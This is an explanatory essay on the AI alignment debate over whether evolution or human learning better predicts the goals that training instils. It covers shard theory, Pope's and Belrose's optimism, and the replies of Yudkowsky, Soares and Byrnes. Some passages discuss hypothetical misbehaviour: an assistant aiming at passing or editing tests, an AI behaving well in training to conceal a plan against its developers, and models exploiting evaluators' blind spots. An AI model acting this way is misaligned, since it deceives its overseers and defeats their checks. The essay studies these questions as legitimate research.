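# Rejecting the evolution analogy while accepting human learning analogies in AI alignment

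## The two analogies and the dispute over them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Modern systems acquire whatever goals they have through training, rather than from code in which developers write those goals down. This leaves open whether a system rewarded for doing X ends up wanting X or something else that happened to go along with X during training.

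Nobody has seen what goals training would produce in a machine far more capable than people, so those who argue about it look for precedents, and two come up constantly. The *evolution analogy* is an inference to AI from natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. The *human learning analogy* is an inference to AI from human upbringing, in which a child with a few inborn pleasures and pains grows into an adult who cares about particular people and causes. Many participants in the debate trust one analogy and dismiss the other.

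In this debate, an *optimist* expects aligning advanced AI to be fairly tractable, and a *pessimist* expects it to fail by default. Both words describe forecasts, but commenters under Nate Soares's *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) fairly complained that they easily come to describe temperaments and tribes. Still, the debate has no better pair of terms.

### How training shapes a network

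A neural network is a large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a language model, text goes in and a probability for each possible next word comes out. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong they are. *Gradient descent* then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. Those slopes together make up the gradient, and the procedure moves each parameter a little way downhill:

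new value = old value − (step size × slope)

A parameter at 2.0 with a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 moves to 1.95. The procedure repeats with a great many batches of text, and no engineer decides the value of any single parameter.

A network that predicts text well can continue any document, including a rude or useless one. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback. The network writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula ties scores to choices:

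probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that people should be equally likely to pick either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that they should pick it about 88% of the time. The reward model then replaces the human raters. The main network writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist stresses that this procedure reinforces sequences of actions that earned reward in the past, often with a penalty for straying far from the network's earlier behavior. She thinks this is much safer than searching all possible programs for the one that collects the most reward.

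Loss and reward depend only on what the network does, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a coding assistant when its program passes a set of tests. The assistant could learn to aim for programs that work, or for passing tests. As long as the tests catch every fault, both aims lead to the same code and earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour when a test is faulty, or when the assistant gains permission to edit the tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that a loss function can be applied to observable behaviour, but that nobody knows a general way to put a particular inner property into a system or to verify that it is there.

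Training data do narrow the possibilities, as Davis's pessimist grants. His example is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. He guesses that the shortest program that does it correctly for every input up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) will also be correct above a googol. A vast number of other programs match it up to that point and go wrong afterwards, so the result depends on the search method selecting for short programs as well as on the data. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone can predict which of the many goals that fit the training gradient descent will produce. Davis's optimist believes people can predict this well enough to choose their training accordingly, though she admits she has no complete theory. His pessimist expects goals that no designer had in mind.

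*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers have produced it in experiments.

### Natural selection and a single life

*Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well an organism passes on its heritable traits, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Ask Biologist's *Is natural selection making humans healthier?* explains it using grandparents. A mother whose parents help her may be able to raise more children, so traits that keep grandparents alive can spread. On average, a child shares half of a parent's variable genes and a niece shares a quarter, so enabling two extra nieces to be born adds about as much to fitness as having one extra child.

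Evolution could shape people's tastes without anyone thinking about fitness. If people who enjoyed sugar, sex and the company of their children left more descendants, those tastes spread. For most of human history, the desire for sex led to pregnancy often enough to serve fitness. Contraception lets couples satisfy that desire without pregnancy, and they know exactly what they are doing. Soares stresses that the inventors of birth control understood how reproduction works but cared about something else. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined people whose only motive was fitness. Women past childbearing would look after their grandchildren until illness made the women a net burden on the family, and would then kill themselves.

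Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing the genome over generations. The genome builds a brain that does its own learning. This is *bi-level optimization*, in which an outer process selects systems that run their own inner learning process. The inner process is *within-lifetime learning*, the changes a single brain undergoes through experience. The genome steers this learning through *reward circuitry*, the innate brain systems that produce pleasure, pain and social reward.

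Quintin Pope, an optimist, thinks people's values typically have a great deal in common with whatever they have found rewarding, and he uses dog-lovers as an example. Suppose a girl grows up with a dog. She gets a little pleasure from its warmth, from playing with it, and from seeing it run to the door when she comes home. Each time, her brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before. Her father also praises her for filling the water bowl. After some years she sees a hungry dog as a problem to fix, and as an adult she gives money to a shelter she will never visit. Natural selection never selected anyone for donating to animal shelters. Her genes made certain experiences pleasant, and as a child she learned to associate those pleasures with dogs. She now cares about the dogs themselves, not the pleasure that taught her to care.

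People disagree about how much of an adult's values comes from this kind of learning. Replying to a question in the LessWrong forum post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution is mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm. He contrasted this view with a school of thought, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, that gives such learning less importance. He placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school.

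| | Natural selection | Within-lifetime learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, over generations | The connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| What steers the change | Success in passing on traits | Reward circuitry and experience | A loss or reward that developers choose |
| What comes out | A species with inborn drives | A person with particular values | A system whose goals nobody wrote down |

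### The two arguments

An argument by analogy moves from a source case, whose outcome people know, to a target case, whose outcome they want to predict. Both arguments have AI training as their target. The evolution analogy takes natural selection as its source:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever traits raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not want to maximize their fitness, as they showed once they had contraception.
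3. AI training is similar in the way that matters: it keeps whatever changes improve a score, and it may produce a general intelligence.
4. Therefore a trained AI may not want what its developers trained it for.

The dispute depends largely on whether the evolution analogy is meant to show that an AI may have different goals from its developers or that it will. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts the weak form, that a process that selects by some criterion can produce something with other goals. It rejects the strong form, that the AI *will* not share its developers' goal. Yudkowsky defends something close to the strong form. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to his recent book with Soares, summarises the book's thesis as the claim that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. Yudkowsky also argues that human behaviour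 diverged from reproductive fitness late, in one fast burst of technology, well after humans had become generally intelligent. If AI follows the same pattern, good behaviour from a weaker system is poor evidence about a stronger one. Soares illustrates this with squirrels, which reproduce diligently and have never invented birth control, but whose behaviour doesn't show what smarter squirrels would do.

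The human learning analogy starts from a single life:

1. A person's reward circuitry and upbringing reinforce some thoughts and actions more than others.
2. The values that the person ends up with usually resemble what experience rewarded, as with the girl and her dog.
3. AI training is similar in the way that matters: it adjusts one network directly, in response to rewards and experiences.
4. Therefore a trained AI's values will probably bear a recognizable relation to what its training rewarded, and developers can influence them by choosing the training.

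Natural selection has an obvious criterion to compare with human wants, but it is harder to say what a child's brain is supposed to learn. In the thread *I'm confused. What is the outer optimization target for human learning?*, the questioner pointed out that if human values are simply whatever humans learn from their surroundings, then humans have learned them by definition and nothing follows. If the target is what parents try to teach, the success rate is unclear, and societies have had a very long time to test their methods. One reply proposed that the target is roughly "the things that causally contributed" to fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation, fear of death and a taste for fatty food. By that standard, human learning has worked well. Another commenter drew a more pessimistic lesson from this proposal, suggesting that perhaps evolution produced these easier targets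 because fitness itself was too hard to instil, even with millions or billions of tries.

### What a difference between cases can prove

A *disanalogy* is a difference between the two cases being compared. Every analogy has some, so a disanalogy weakens an argument only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. Suppose that a drug damages the livers of mice, and a chemist warns that it may damage human livers too. It would be irrelevant to object that mice have tails. A serious objection would be that the drug harmed the mice because they have an enzyme, which people lack, that turns it into a poison. This would not show that the drug is safe for people, only that the results in mice are no longer a reason to think it dangerous.

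Neither side denies that gradient descent differs from natural selection. The *Resources for Chapter 4* page of Yudkowsky and Soares's book website lists how the two differ among the questions the chapter covers. Davis's pessimist grants the differences but says they are irrelevant to the lessons he draws. Pope considers them relevant. In a comment under Soares's post, he wrote that details specific to evolution explain what happened in evolution, and that the inference to machine learning fails because machine learning lacks those details. Deciding between these views requires identifying what made humans diverge from fitness and then checking whether AI training has that feature.

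A person can also give up the evolution analogy and keep the conclusion it was used to support. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* held that the real argument doesn't depend on evolution. In the commenter's view, optimizing a complicated object until it scores well does not show how it achieves the score, so nobody can say with confidence how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. For someone who reasons this way, evolution is one illustration among several, and dropping it does little to weaken the argument.

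### The charges and the people

A *double standard* here means counting a difference against one analogy while ignoring the same difference, or an equally relevant one, in the other. Both sides face a version of this charge.

One objection to the optimists is that they dismiss the analogy to natural selection because it differs from gradient descent, yet take encouragement from human brains, which also differ from artificial networks, for example in having inborn drives. If such differences disqualify the first analogy, they should also disqualify the second.

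One argument against the pessimists is that they treat natural selection as a precedent despite its many differences from AI training, yet when someone points to children who grow up kind, they answer that an AI is nothing like a child. If such differences don't automatically rule out the evolution analogy, they shouldn't automatically rule out the human learning analogy either.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of the dispute in *AGI Ruin*, where he criticized readers who give great weight to other evidence and little to the one known case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. The reverse charge is based on *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another page of the book's website, where he and Soares write that "an AI is really unlike a human infant".

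Six people do most of the arguing:

- Quintin Pope argues that human learning is far better evidence about AI than evolution is, and, as Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports, he won a $50,000 essay prize in 2023 for an attack on the idea that AI will suddenly break from human values as its abilities grow.
- Alex Turner developed *shard theory* with Pope, the hypothesis that values are many context-dependent influences on decisions, built up by past reinforcement.
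- Nora Belrose wrote "AI is easy to control" with Pope, an essay that puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known user of the evolution analogy.
- Nate Soares is MIRI's president and, as AI Frontiers' summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) sets out, argues with Yudkowsky in that book that humanity would by default lose control of superhuman AI.
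- Steven Byrnes prefers the human learning analogy, as the optimists do, and yet in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* he describes himself as much more pessimistic than they are.

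## Why shard theorists prefer human learning to evolution as evidence

Pope and Turner prefer human learning to evolution as an analogy because they think AI training resembles only the process by which people learn their values. In *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out their view that natural selection built a learning system, which then built each person's values.

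### How values form, according to shard theory

In shard theory, a shard is one of the context-dependent influences that make up a person's values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. A woman's reward circuitry responds when her friend smiles. Her brain traces the reward back to the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to visit or the idea for a joke (researchers call this credit assignment), and strengthens them. After enough smiles, just seeing the friend's name on her phone makes her want to visit.

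In his interview with Filan (2023) for AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope compared reward to a chisel that shapes a person's values. The resulting values are about things like friends, dogs or justice, not reward. He also described how new things become rewarding. If a dog trainer makes a sound before each treat, the sound eventually works as a reward without the treat.

According to Pope, a brain learns mostly by predicting what it is about to see, hear and feel, and rewards then steer the resulting understanding. A language model also learns mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement learning on top. Pope counts this resemblance as evidence for the human learning analogy because engineers found the design while looking for whatever worked.

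Filan asked for evidence that did not presuppose the resemblance. Pope cited studies in which researchers recorded activity in the brain's language areas while people processed text, and ran the same text through a language model. A linear formula could predict the recordings from the model's internal activity, and it did much better with a trained model than with one whose parameters were random. This is good evidence that brains and language models represent language similarly, but much weaker evidence that they acquire goals similarly, which the analogy depends on.

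Pope concludes from two unusual groups of people that human values survive large changes in data and hardware. Blind people have much the same morals as everyone else, even though they get very different sensory data and natural selection probably never adapted human learning to blindness. People who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth also behave, he said, almost exactly like others. But blind people still have the usual inborn rewards and mostly grow up in ordinary families, so we can't infer from them what would happen to a learner with different rewards.

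### What the genome can specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argued that evolution could not have written the important values directly into the genome, though that would be a simpler explanation. He started from a problem that AI developers face. Suppose they want an AI that values trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is, and they would like to write code that counts the trees the AI believes exist. But they cannot write this code before training, because they don't yet know which parts of the network will represent trees.

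A child eventually learns what death is, but the concept forms at no predictable place in the brain. Turner therefore thinks that genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts of family, status or cheating on a partner. Genes can, however, build circuits that connect to the senses, because signals from the eye arrive by predictable routes. An inborn circuit that releases reward in response to cute faces would therefore be possible.

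Turner cites people blind from birth in answer to the objection that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everybody. Their brains are arranged very differently, so a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in its usual place would miss it, yet they still care about other people.

The numbers of genes and synapses also support the shard theorists' view. *The heritability of human values* criticized shard theory using behaviour genetics, and a reply to it pointed out that people have around 25,000 genes and around 100 trillion synapses (connections between brain cells), or about 4 billion synapses per gene. The reply also guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

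Genes clearly influence values. Filan noted that twins raised apart share many preferences, and Pope said his starting guess for any trait is half genes and half environment. He thinks the genetic half works indirectly. For example, genes make sugar more rewarding to some people, who then learn to love ice cream, and genes might make some people more religious by making awe more rewarding.

An experiment on rats suggests how far indirect control can reach. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope and Byrnes both explain this by proposing that rats are born with a circuit that learns during life to predict which things taste of salt, and that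 a simple inborn rule makes those things attractive when the body is short of salt.

Commenters under Turner's essay thought genes might reach quite complex concepts by such routes. One mentioned imprinting, in which a crude inborn detector picks out roughly the right object early in life and a learned concept then takes over. A gosling, for example, follows the first large thing that moves. Another argued that elaborate machinery for handling hunger and danger evolved long before large brains, which then only had to be connected to it. Turner first put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting mental events at about 4%, then at 8%, then at 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers found a way to steer what an artificial network learns into chosen parts of it.

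Human learning is a better guide to AI training if genes reach few concepts directly. Genes would then be in much the same position as AI developers, who choose the rewards and the training procedure but cannot write values into the network. The more concepts genes reach directly, the more human values owe to inborn machinery that no AI has, which weakens the comparison.

### Screening off evolution

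Pope's 2022 essay in the series relies on the fact that natural selection never acted on anybody's values directly. It acted on genes, and genes affect values only through the learning process and the reward circuitry that they build. So once someone knows a person's learning process, rewards and environment, knowing about evolution adds nothing further about that person's values. In the language of probability, those facts *screen off* evolution:

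P(values | learning process, rewards, environment, evolution) = P(values | learning process, rewards, environment)

The vertical bar means "given". In a simpler case, a breeder's aims affect a tomato plant's height only through the seed. Someone who knows exactly which seed was planted, and what soil and weather it had, cannot predict the plant's height any better by learning what the breeder wanted.

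In practice, nobody knows a person's learning process and rewards exactly, so evolution is still useful for guessing at them. For instance, it gives a reason to expect an inborn taste for sugar. The equation also applies only to humans. It separates the relation between fitness and human values from the relation between a person's rewards and their values, but it does not settle which of these AI training will resemble.

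### Pope's five reasons

Pope argues that gradient descent directly changes the parameters that do an AI's thinking, much as experience directly changes the connections that do a person's, whereas natural selection affects a person's thinking only through genes. The genome also has very few adjustable parts compared with the neural networks of 2022, let alone a brain, and experience in machine learning strongly suggests that the number of adjustable parts affects how a system learns. Pope grants that evolution, human learning and AI training all differ from one another in many ways, but he claims that human learning is, on balance, the closest match to AI training.

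He also argues that human learning provides more evidence. The human species evolved once, while billions of people have each acquired values with a slightly different brain and upbringing. These cases are far from independent, since people share nearly all their genes and many of their circumstances, so the advantage is smaller than the number of people suggests. But researchers can still learn from the differences between people. For example, they can ask whether children who grow up with dogs become adults who care about dogs, a kind of comparison that a single evolutionary history doesn't allow.

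Pope agrees that all these people occupy one tiny corner of the space of possible minds, which greatly limits what anyone can infer from them about AI. His third reason is that the evolution of human values is an even narrower sample of the ways an optimization process can produce values. That is a reason to prefer human learning to evolution, but hardly a reason to put much trust in human learning.

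The fourth reason is that human learning is easier to study than human evolution. Humans evolved hundreds of thousands of years ago in environments that scientists know only in outline, and scientists are still unsure what selection pressure made humans so intelligent. In contrast, researchers can observe children as they learn and run experiments with them.

Pope's fifth reason is the most ambitious, because it offers an explanation of why evolution failed. No ancestral human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Nor could experience have supplied one, since nothing that early humans saw or heard revealed the existence of genes. Natural selection can only spread a trait that some individuals have and others lack. A standard equation makes this plain, if children inherit the trait faithfully:

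change in a trait's average per generation = covariance of the trait with number of offspring ÷ average number of offspring

The covariance measures how strongly individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. If nobody cares about genetic fitness as such, everybody scores zero on that trait, so the covariance is zero and the average stays at zero in every generation. Turner made the same point in terms of shard theory, arguing that reward strengthens thoughts a person actually has, so a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value it.

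The things people do value, such as lollipops and other people, are easy to form concepts of. Pope infers that AI developers do not face the obstacle that evolution probably could not overcome. One reader raised the harder case of doing what is right, which many people value even though philosophers still disagree about what rightness is, and asked how developers could ensure that an AI learned to value the correct version.

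A model can also have a concept without caring about it. A language model that has read a vast amount of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn what people mean by kindness. Pope's argument shows that the model could come to value kindness, whereas an early human could not have come to value genetic fitness. It does not show that training would make the model value kindness.

### How much weight the human evidence gets

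Pope gave about 60% of the weight of evidence to human learning, about 4% to evolution and about 36% to everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine-learning results. He admitted that he had not considered these rough numbers very deeply. In a note he later added to the essay, he said he had since learned more about deep learning theory and had moved quite a lot of weight towards machine-learning results.

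In a footnote to his prize-winning essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope wrote that he did not find even human learning all that informative. He thought it was still far more informative than evolution, but called that "such a stupidly low bar."

By 2023 Pope held a more modest view of human learning as evidence, and thought that forecasts about AI should rest mostly on evidence from AI development. These revisions bear on the charge of a double standard, because he would have a lot to justify if he treated human learning as a reliable precedent and evolution as worthless.

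### Separate training runs

The *sharp left turn* is the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new areas, while the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. Its supporters often cite the rapid growth of technology late in human history, during which people's behaviour diverged from what would increase their genetic fitness. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argued that both the rapid growth and the divergence had causes that AI training lacks.

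On the divergence from fitness, he argues that ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs, which started from much the same point but used different data. Each brain begins learning early in life and continues until death. He therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in their ancestral environment and that the same humans then behaved differently in the modern one. If developers trained one copy of a network on chess and a fresh copy on poker, nobody would be surprised that the two played differently, or would call it a failure of the chess player to generalize. Goal misgeneralization requires a single trained system that takes the wrong goal into a new situation.

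Pope's point about training runs is convincing if the trained system is the brain. Someone could answer that it is the genome. Natural selection shaped the genome in one environment, and nearly the same genome now builds brains in another, where people leave fewer descendants than they could. Pope chooses the brain because he thinks gradient descent resembles within-lifetime learning more than it resembles natural selection, so his point about training runs depends on that claim about mechanism.

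To explain the sudden growth in human abilities, Pope compared how animals and people pass on what they learn. When most animals die, everything they learned is lost, and only genes carry anything forward. People teach their children. He assumed, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

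Pope estimates that each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one adjustment to the species. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates for each evolutionary one, so he estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, and an update to a brain may carry less information than a change in the gene pool, although Pope thinks it probably carries more. Precision hardly matters, though, because culture would still be about 1,000 times faster with only one brain update a minute.

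AI developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run. Unlike evolution, they don't let a network learn for a billion steps, delete it, change the design slightly and start again. Pope notes that researchers have tried bi-level methods, including one that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance. To repeat what happened with humans, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

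Pope illustrates this with a story about engineers who want to build very powerful cars. Someone warns them that such cars tend to explode, because an earlier company, EVO-Inc., made powerful cars that sometimes exploded. The engineers discover that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid the problem by not fitting landmines. They may still have to worry about burning fuel tanks, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records would be a misleading guide to that risk. Engineers who followed them would put armour between the driver and the wheels, which does nothing to stop a fuel fire.

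The story works because a landmine fully explains an explosion. People disagree about what explains the human case, and Zvi Mowshowitz, among others, has disputed Pope's explanation. If part of the cause is more general, in that strong selection on behaviour tends to produce motives that only correlate with the selected result, evolution would still be a useful warning, whatever else was peculiar about it.

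A later reader of the essay asked whether newer AI systems had come closer to Pope's conditions. Many now write a very long chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks a little like an inner process running between updates. Another reader replied that developers can train on the contents of the reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot record an animal's observations in its offspring's genes. The model also carries whatever it has learned about human values into each new problem. But the second reader expected training to push the reasoning away from readable language, which would weaken the reply.

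Pope did not rule out sudden progress by other routes. AIs might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. He thought the second was more dangerous, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design, and repeated rounds of gathering data and training on it could shift those values away from ones people find acceptable.

### People as working examples

In another of the 2022 essays, Turner considers what to learn from humans once evolution is set aside. His approach, which he credits to Pope, is to take whatever alignment problem seems worrying and ask how humans deal with it.

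Turner's example is the problem of designing an AI that cares about diamonds. He points out that some people already care about diamonds because of their genes and experience, so a mechanism that produces this certainly exists, and researchers could find it. Theorists had instead imagined idealized mathematical agents and asked how to define a diamond so that the definition would survive new discoveries in physics. Nothing guarantees that a mechanism exists for a scheme that starts from an imagined agent.

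Turner wants to understand value formation well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds or, if he prefers, one that presses green buttons forever. He explicitly rejects extrapolations such as inferring that a superhuman AI will love people because people love dogs. He concedes that humans may prove too hard to understand. He also concedes that they may have special features without which they would grow up with quite different values, in which case, he says, it would be important to identify them.

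Pope gave Filan a further reason for imitating the human process, using the analogy of copying a painting. A printed photograph reproduces the colours better than any human copyist could, but a copyist with a brush may reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record. Pope suspects that human values have similar features that nobody would think to list, so he would rather reproduce the process that forms those values.

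Critics doubted that the process would carry over to AI. One commenter on Turner's essay wrote that people treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they are not well aligned with animals, which have much less. A defender answered that birds cannot lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can. The defender argued that until someone knows why some people come to care about animals, nobody can say that the mechanism would fail in an AI.

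In another discussion, a critic compared human values to the place where a bullet landed, with no reason to expect a second shot to hit the same spot. One of Pope's collaborators agreed that this was true of evolution but not of learning. He imagined a version of the critic who grew up finding spiders rewarding instead of small fluffy animals. He thought the two versions would get along well enough and could agree to give part of the galaxy to rabbits and part to spiders. But swapping one reward for another in an otherwise normal human brain is a small change. An AI's rewards may differ from a child's in almost every respect, and the example is little help in judging what would happen in that case.

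### People and their own rewards

Pope does not claim that human learning produces perfect alignment. People are misaligned with their own reward if the standard is how strongly their reward circuitry responds. His example involves wireheading, which means stimulating that circuitry directly. Suppose pressing a button would wirehead a man, giving him more reward than anything else could, but would also kill a family member he loves. Most people would not press it, because earlier rewards taught them to love their families.

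One critic thought "misalignment" was the wrong word because evolution selected brains for leaving descendants, not for maximizing reward. The example still gives pessimists some support. If AIs come to relate to reward as people do, developers will not get systems that want exactly what training rewarded.

Pope is not alarmed, because the values people acquire are recognizably related to their rewards, and he expects that relation to last as a person becomes more powerful. If a dog-lover gained enormous influence over the future, he says, dogs would be very unlikely to disappear. He allows that the choice of person matters, and that many people would ruin themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. Nobody has ever had nearly that much power, so his confidence about the dogs rests on an untested prediction about people.

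## Childhood and parenting as evidence in "AI is easy to control"

In "AI is easy to control", from late 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose made an argument about upbringing that needs much less resemblance between people and AIs than shard theory does. Parents have poor tools for shaping a child's values, they argue, yet most children turn out reasonably well. AI developers have far better tools, so they should have an easier job. Belrose had already published most of this argument in September 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research.

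### From crude tools to better ones

Parents can see almost nothing of what happens in a child's brain. Belrose points out that electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons, and that scanners detect coarse effects such as changes in blood flow. If a boy hits his sister, nobody can find the synapses responsible, let alone adjust them. His parents can set an example, praise him for sharing and send him to his room. These methods depend on drives he already has, such as a liking for praise, and they sometimes fail because children may do the opposite of what their parents tell them just to rebel.

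Belrose and Pope find it striking how well such methods still work. Most people absorb the values of their culture and are reasonably prosocial, meaning they tend to cooperate with and help others. Belrose and Pope concede that many people are selfish when they can get away with it.

Developers can read and change every parameter of a neural network. Gradient descent uses this access to improve the network on whatever criterion the developers have chosen. Developers also control the network's inputs. Unlike parents, they can restore an earlier copy after an experiment and try something else on the same system.

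The argument has four steps:

1. Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment.
2. Most children nevertheless become reasonably prosocial adults.
3. Developers can adjust an AI's parameters directly, choose its data and repeat their experiments.
4. Therefore developers should find it easier to give an AI good values than parents find it to raise a good child.

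"AI is easy to control" argues from a harder case to an easier one. If parents can shape children with limited tools, developers can expect to shape AIs more easily with better ones. The paper doesn't claim that AIs are like children, and several of the differences support its argument. For example, developers can copy an AI or reset it to an earlier state, which parents can't do with a child. A critic therefore needs to identify a difference that makes AIs harder to shape, not just show that they are unlike infants.

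The conclusion is also comparative. Belrose takes her standard of success from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who counts an assistant as aligned if it is trying its hardest to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. That standard is sensible for an assistant, but step 2 concerns people who live among others about as powerful as themselves and may behave worse when nobody can stop them. Pessimists worry about an AI that nobody can stop. Developers would have to do considerably better than the average parent, and the argument does not show how much better their tools will let them do.

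### What direct access allows

Belrose and Pope call gradient descent a "white box" method and parenting a "black box" one. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares objected that having a network's parameters is very far from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied that the distinction had almost nothing to do with understanding. He meant that an optimizer with direct access to a system controls it better than one that can only influence it from outside, even if the person using the optimizer has no idea how the system works.

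Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested dropping both terms and agreeing on two facts. If a language model answers "apple", it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". But anyone who has the model can view all its parameters and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even to a mouse. Byrnes thought neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

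Because of this direct access, Belrose thinks gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. She argues that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, the parts of the network that encoded the plan would contribute nothing to its score. Gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, so it would repurpose those parts for something more useful.

This argument works for a plan that has no effect on behaviour during training. But an AI might behave well in training *because* of its plan, having worked out that good behaviour will get it through training. The plan would then help produce the high score, so there would be no pressure from gradient descent to remove it. Belrose can answer that an AI that just wants to help is a simpler solution, since it doesn't need a plan to reach the same behaviour. That may be true, but it depends on which networks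 gradient descent tends to find, which direct access to the parameters does not establish.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks accepted most of the advantages that Belrose and Pope list, but worried about the gap between what looks good to human evaluators and what they actually want. A girl whose parents punish every lie they detect may become honest, or she may learn to lie better. If evaluators regularly give high scores to subtle errors they miss, a more powerful optimizer will produce more of those errors. Marks added that people aren't an especially reassuring precedent, since many become addicted to things that act directly on their reward circuitry.

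Byrnes's larger complaint was that the essay's claims hold only for AIs trained like the language models of 2023. He expects the most powerful AIs to keep learning as they work, as people do. He gave the example of working out something important about string theory while sitting in bed. If an AI can do that, controlling what it sees is less of a safeguard. Developers also can't rely on repeatable experiments if the AI's parameters change when it reads the morning newspaper. He also noted that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so brains evidently don't always remove hidden plans, even if gradient descent does.

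Belrose flatly denied that her case depended on language models. She thought it held whenever developers used direct optimization to align an AI. Developers could let the AI learn for a while in different environments and see what happened. They could cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state. She also asked why anyone would expect human reward circuitry to erase all secret desires.

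Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, partly took her side. He wrote that if someone had spent a year observing his mind and testing it under controlled conditions, his reading one newspaper would not make their predictions worthless. Byrnes answered that the right comparison was with how a person's values change over years. He expects future AIs to work like the founder of a company, who must keep learning new things, and he distrusts plans that rely on testing an AI once and assuming it will stay much the same. Belrose's controls would still help with such an AI, but developers would have to keep applying them after deployment, when they can no longer choose everything it encounters.

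### "We are the innate reward system"

In her September essay, Belrose also compares developers with the child's reward circuitry. Because this circuitry changes an animal's brain directly, it is more like gradient descent than like a parent, though Belrose considers it a crude version. She thinks it works very well and writes that it "reliably imprints a set of motivational invariants" in everyone, including empathy for friends, parental instincts and a wish for revenge. The signals that do this must be simple enough for the genome to encode, and they are easy to trick.

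Belrose infers that similarly simple rewards could align an AI of at least human level. She suggests that developers may even have an advantage, because their current reward models are much too sophisticated to fit in a genome. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," she writes. Byrnes said he was not sure what this meant even for language models. Belrose explained that it just means developers directly update the AI's circuitry.

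So the developer has two counterparts in human life, parents and the brain's reward circuitry. Parents already solve their problem fairly well from outside the learner, and the developer faces the same problem with better tools. In the second comparison, the developer acts from inside the learner, and the evidence is that directly applied rewards produce much the same motives in nearly everyone. This comparison depends more on brains and AI training being alike, since it needs rewards to work similarly in both.

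"AI is easy to control" also relies on human reward circuitry, which natural selection built, although Belrose calls the evolution analogy "now-debunked" and refers readers to Pope's essay on the sharp left turn. She denies that humans are "aligned to evolution" and says that they are aligned to the values that their reward circuitry predictably produces in their environment. She argues that an anthropologist observing people 100,000 years ago would not have said that they were trying to have as many babies as possible. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, parental care and revenge, and might have correctly predicted that these would last.

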